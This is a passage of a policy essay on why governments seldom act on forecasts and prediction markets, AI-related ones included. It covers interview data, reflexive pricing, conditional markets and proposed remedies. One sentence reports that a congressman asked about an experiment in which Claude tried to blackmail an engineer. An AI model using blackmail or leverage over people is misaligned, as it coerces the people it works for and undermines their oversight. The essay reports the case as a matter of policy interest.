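| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
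| People didn't know that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't understand or trust the method | 8% |

These percentages are rough. The three researchers inferred the obstacles from answers about remedies, and counted an obstacle if any one of them thought it relevant. They also found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, though people with ties to forecasting have no obvious motive to understate its use.

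No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding expired in 2020. One interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another, a former analyst, had assumed that the forecasters were bored employees "who did not have an actual job".

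British ministries seem no more receptive. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* is a personal account by someone who led the Treasury team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. The writer warns that if a paper for a minister contains a percentage, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical, and says some ministers could not read a graph properly. The writer has also talked to dozens of policy officials about the big forecasting platforms' reports, and most laughed and said they had no time to read them. The writer competes with those platforms for grants, but the account agrees with the American interviews.

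Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting tournament, has attracted many forecasts, but nobody has published a count of the decisions they changed, which is what a sponsor needs to know. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) offers the tournament as a possible model because its users had made 19,000 forecasts by November 2021. INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would compare forecasts on identical questions about science and technology.

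### Public prices without a public user

Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 contracts of 2021 came about as close to the economists' ideal as any exchange's contracts have. But they drew only about $8,000 each, and Asterisk reports that no hospital system or disease-tracking agency seems to have adopted them. Those organizations were probably better off not using the contracts, which failed to predict the Omicron surge in Germany.

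Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact", according to the Asterisk writer, its former chief technology officer. Thin trading can't explain that lack of impact. Yet the writer cancelled a trip in February 2020 because of a Metaculus forecast about COVID-19, and would otherwise have been stranded. The writer also names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of the contracts on the 2026 Iran war. A traveler with a ticket and a company with a tanker near the Strait of Hormuz must each decide what to do by a certain date, and each knows roughly what level of risk would change the decision.

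Scott Alexander, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, admits in *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) that accurate public prices have not revolutionized society, as he had expected they would. Traders had put $6 million into a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power that month. Its price of 20 cents, which implied a 20% chance, helped Alexander judge the protests there, but he could only guess at who might act differently if the chance were 40%. He also suspects that the exchanges list the wrong questions. He would like to know whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race, but that question is hard to settle and depends on a policy that may never be adopted.

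### Which AI forecasts reach governments?

Governments do receive some forecasts about AI. *Powerful Predictions* recounts that Epoch AI, a research institute studying trends in AI, reported supporting the work of Britain's science ministry and the European Commission's research centre in 2023. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago helped the Forecasting Research Institute write *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

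A government-backed report on AI safety by an international panel describes how AI might slow, level off or speed up by 2030. It deliberately makes no specific recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026). Legislators have shown interest in test results. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer (*Congress Asks Better Questions*).

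All of this material came with an explanation, whether a trend line, an expert's reasoning or a description of what the model did, and none of it came from a market. These cases are evidence that governments paid attention to the material, but none shows a government choosing differently because of a forecast.

### Why a number gets set aside

Officials often have no decision that depends on the forecast. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that few important foreign policy choices depended on whether a risk was 20% or 40%. Another complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because the tools' designers asked about whatever they could measure. The former Treasury adviser thinks the problem starts earlier, because senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools for governments keep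 finding that their users want help choosing questions more than they want probabilities.

A number alone also gives an official little to argue with. Only 8% of the interviewees volunteered distrust of the method as an obstacle, though Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that people might have formed stronger views if the forecasts had been more widely used. Ciocca and colleagues, apparently drawing on the same 25 interviews, report that officials would want other information alongside a forecast, including the evidence for and against it, who took part and who wrote the question.

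Most of the officials preferred percentages to words, and one wanted them rounded to the nearest five so as not to exaggerate their precision. They had good reason to prefer percentages, because the words are vague. When the interviewers asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers ranged from 50% to 75%, and US intelligence standards define "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%. This preference doesn't fit well with the former Treasury adviser's account of private offices and senior officials who send percentages back. But the interviewees came from national security, where people are probably more used to estimates of risk.

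Numerical forecasts also make blame easier to assign. One interviewee thought that middle managers would fear forecasts because they leave a record of who was wrong. In the hospital example, an official who did nothing at 8% would have made the right choice, but after a shutdown an inquiry would find a published warning in the files. An official who takes the precaution at 13% spends $10 million, and in 87 cases out of 100 there would have been no shutdown to prevent. Nobody will ever know whether this was one of those cases, so the official can't prove that the money was well spent.

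Crowd forecasts also threaten people's standing, because they give a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. Laura Gilbert, formerly of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, has described policy experts dismissing her models. She concluded that experts often rely on personal confidence instead of measured accuracy (Pignataro, 2026, *Predicting the Future*). A public price has a further disadvantage in security agencies, where people have learned to treat classified information as "gospel", as one of the American officials put it.

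### When acting on a price makes it wrong

If officials did act on prices, the prices would become harder to interpret. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a hospital shuts down, and the risk of a shutdown is 13% without a precaution and zero with it. Everyone knows that an agency will buy the precaution if the price is above 10 cents. At 13 cents, the agency would act and the contract would be worthless, so traders would sell. But at 5 cents, the agency would do nothing and the contract would be worth 13 cents, so traders would buy.

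The price can settle only at 10 cents, and only if traders think there is about a 23% chance that the agency will act at that price (77% of 13 cents is 10 cents). If the underlying risk were 40% instead of 13%, the price could still settle at 10 cents, with traders seeing a 75% chance that the agency will act (25% of 40 cents is 10 cents). An official could not tell from the price whether the risk was 13% or 40%.

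Successful intervention would also make the market look less accurate. Each time the price rose to 13 cents and the agency prevented the shutdown, the contract would settle as "no", and the warning would look like a false alarm. A market that helped officials prevent many accidents could end up with a worse Brier score than one that everybody ignored.

Some forecasts help bring about the outcome they predict. If a contract on the passage of an AI safety bill trades at 5 cents, donors may stop supporting the bill and legislators may spend their time on something else, which makes it less likely to pass. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, calls a market reflexive when its price influences the outcome, whether that makes the forecast more or less likely to come true. He accepts that the evidence for such effects is mixed and that people often overstate them. The effects seem to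 be much stronger among donors, journalists and politicians than among ordinary voters.

An exchange could avoid the circularity by cancelling the contract and refunding everyone if the agency buys the precaution. The price would then estimate the risk of a shutdown without the precaution, which is what the agency needs to know. But a manipulator could push the price above 10 cents for free, because the agency would then buy the precaution and trigger the refund. The agency would have to leave some chance that it won't buy the precaution even at a high price, so that manipulators could lose money.

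### Conditional markets

A conditional contract is void unless a specified condition holds, and a pair of them can be used to compare two policies. Suppose legislators are considering a safety rule for AI agents. One contract pays 1 cent for every AI incident next year if the rule passes, and the other pays 1 cent for every incident if it doesn't. After the vote, the exchange cancels the contract whose condition wasn't met and refunds its traders. If the "rule" contract trades at 48 cents and the "no rule" contract at 60, the prices imply a forecast of 12 fewer incidents if the rule passes, but the rule itself may not account for the difference.

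Such prices can be accurate and still mislead. In the example below, the rule always cuts incidents by a fifth, but legislators are much more likely to pass it if the coming year looks dangerous.

| | Chance | Chance that the rule passes | Incidents with the rule | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 50% | 80% | 80 | 100 |
| Calm year | 50% | 20% | 16 | 20 |

If the rule passes, there is an 80% chance that the year is dangerous, so traders should expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 16, or about 67 incidents. If it fails, they should expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20, or 36. The contracts will trade at 67 and 36 cents. Although every trader would have forecast correctly, an opponent of the rule could cite these prices as proof that it nearly doubles the number of incidents.

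Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, where traders bet on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the decision. By then traders should know what kind of year is coming. In a dangerous year the prices would be 80 cents with the rule and 100 without, and in a calm year 16 and 20. Traders forecasting today should average these to 48 and 60, and the 12-cent gap is the rule's true effect. Alexander admits that this fails if decision-makers know something traders don't. That is a serious problem for AI incidents, because developers report some of them to governments in confidence. The scheme also needs four markets, each with enough informed traders.

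The Tony Blair Institute would instead have the public body promise to follow the prices. Its example is a school board with $10 million to spend on one of three literacy programmes. Traders bet on whether each programme would raise test scores by a set amount, the board adopts the one with the highest price, and the exchange cancels the bets on the other two. Because the board's choice depends only on the prices, it can't reveal anything traders hadn't already taken into account. The institute would use average prices and let the board start again if all three were very low.

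A school board might be able to promise to act as a market indicates, but a legislature can't bind itself to vote that way, and few voters would want it to. A safety agency could take the more modest step of choosing at random which hospitals to inspect first. Traders would then know that the inspected hospitals were no more dangerous than the rest, so the difference between the prices for the two groups would reflect the inspections. But inspectors find incidents that would otherwise stay hidden, so the contracts should settle on something like hours of interrupted service instead of the number of reported incidents.

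Officials have not used conditional forecasts either. Metaculus has tried them, but the Asterisk writer reports that institutions didn't adopt them and that forecasters faced serious technical barriers.

### Do prices get too much respect?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that people will defer to these prices too readily. Rohanifar and colleagues call the problem "prediction laundering". They take the idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who described how one person can pass on a claim tentatively and another can accept it as settled fact. They argue that this happens in four stages in a prediction market. First, the exchange decides which futures people can bet on. Second, its display combines hedges, hunches and informed bets into a single percentage. Third, the display obscures how much of that percentage comes from a few large traders. Fourth, the settled contract leaves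 no record of the arguments over how to settle it.

Their evidence comes from watching Polymarket and its users' discussions for four months and from sessions with 27 people, whom they recruited mostly through professional and academic contacts. These methods are a good way to find out how a price can mislead, but they can't show how often prices mislead officials.

Nechepurenko worries that a price can influence people even when it is a poor forecast, because each person knows that others have seen it too. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% in about a day. Donors and party leaders could then react to the odds as well as to the debate. Over the same night, the price of a Trump victory rose 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. Nechepurenko also cites a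 comparison of exchanges in the 2024 elections in which the most prominent one was the least accurate.

He proposes an index of how much influence a price change will have, which multiplies measures of how long the change lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely it is spread among traders. His scores for three events in 2024 are partly guesses because he had no direct data on how widely the trading was spread, and he didn't measure what donors or journalists did afterward. The index would also be a poor test of whether to believe a price, because one-sided trading can mean that informed people agree or, as he notes, that somebody is manipulating a thin market.

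The officials in the American interviews ignored prices from an obscure internal system, while the critics who fear that people trust prices too much are writing about numbers on television. A subsidized AI market could be both ignored and trusted too much. The agency that needed the forecast might never look at it, while campaigners quote a "government-backed" 30% that came from the bets of five people.

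Without the prices, officials would go back to experts, who aren't neutral either. An expert's "moderately likely" could mean 50% or 75%, and experts seldom have to show how often they were right. A price at least leaves a record that anyone can check. The critics' complaint is strongest against the way exchanges display prices, and Rohanifar and colleagues propose a display that shows the disagreement behind the number. A sponsor could require this in return for funding. The exchange would publish, next to each price, the number of traders, the share held by the largest, the cost of moving the price by five points and any dispute over the rules.

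### Getting an office to use the forecast

Ciocca and colleagues recommend that policymakers submit their own questions. A sponsor could ask a health ministry to list the choices it faces over the next two years, such as whether to make hospitals keep a manual backup for systems that AI agents run. The ministry may need help making the list if the former Treasury adviser is right that officials often can't say which risks matter. For each choice, officials would then write down what they would do if the market price were 3%, 8% or 13%. If their answer is the same at all three prices, the sponsor can drop the question and save the subsidy.

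Where the answers differ, the office can agree on a threshold before trading starts. It could promise that if the weekly average price passed 10 cents, it would decide within two weeks whether to buy the precaution, and would publish its reasons. An official who followed this procedure would have some protection from blame, whichever way the decision turned out. Making the precaution automatic would be unwise, because of the circular pricing described above and because a known trigger gives manipulators a target. Juliette Kayyem, a security specialist at Harvard, wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision" and no further, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026).

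Nobody has tested such a promise on AI, but the idea has some support inside government. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement, and 60% of the interviewees said yes. Opponents predicted that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. Many interviewees had more confidence in a "champion", a senior official who asks for the forecasts and controls some money. One thought a few crowd forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing would quickly persuade other offices to use them. Relying on a champion is risky for a five-year contract, however, because the champion will probably change jobs before it settles.

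Written reasons are the easiest remedy to start with. In February 2026 the Swift Centre opened a competition that gave entrants forecasts for five AI scenarios, on topics including agents' abilities, jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants had to turn the forecasts into policy advice, using a four-page template like those officials use for submissions to political leaders. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The centre's head, a former Treasury adviser, thinks numbers help most when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart and have to explain why.

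A market doesn't produce such a brief, so the sponsor has to pay someone to write it. An analyst on $150,000 a year who spent two days a month on one question would cost about $16,000 a year, or roughly $470,000 for thirty questions. The analyst can't know why people traded. The Lowy Institute's *Wanna bet* lists as an advantage of markets inside intelligence agencies that people can show how confident they are without disclosing what they know, and an engineer who can't discuss a laboratory's tests could do the same. The brief can still set out the public evidence and estimate what price that evidence would justify. If it justifies a price of 5 cents and the contract has traded at 15 cents for a month, the office has a reason to ask the laboratory for its test records.
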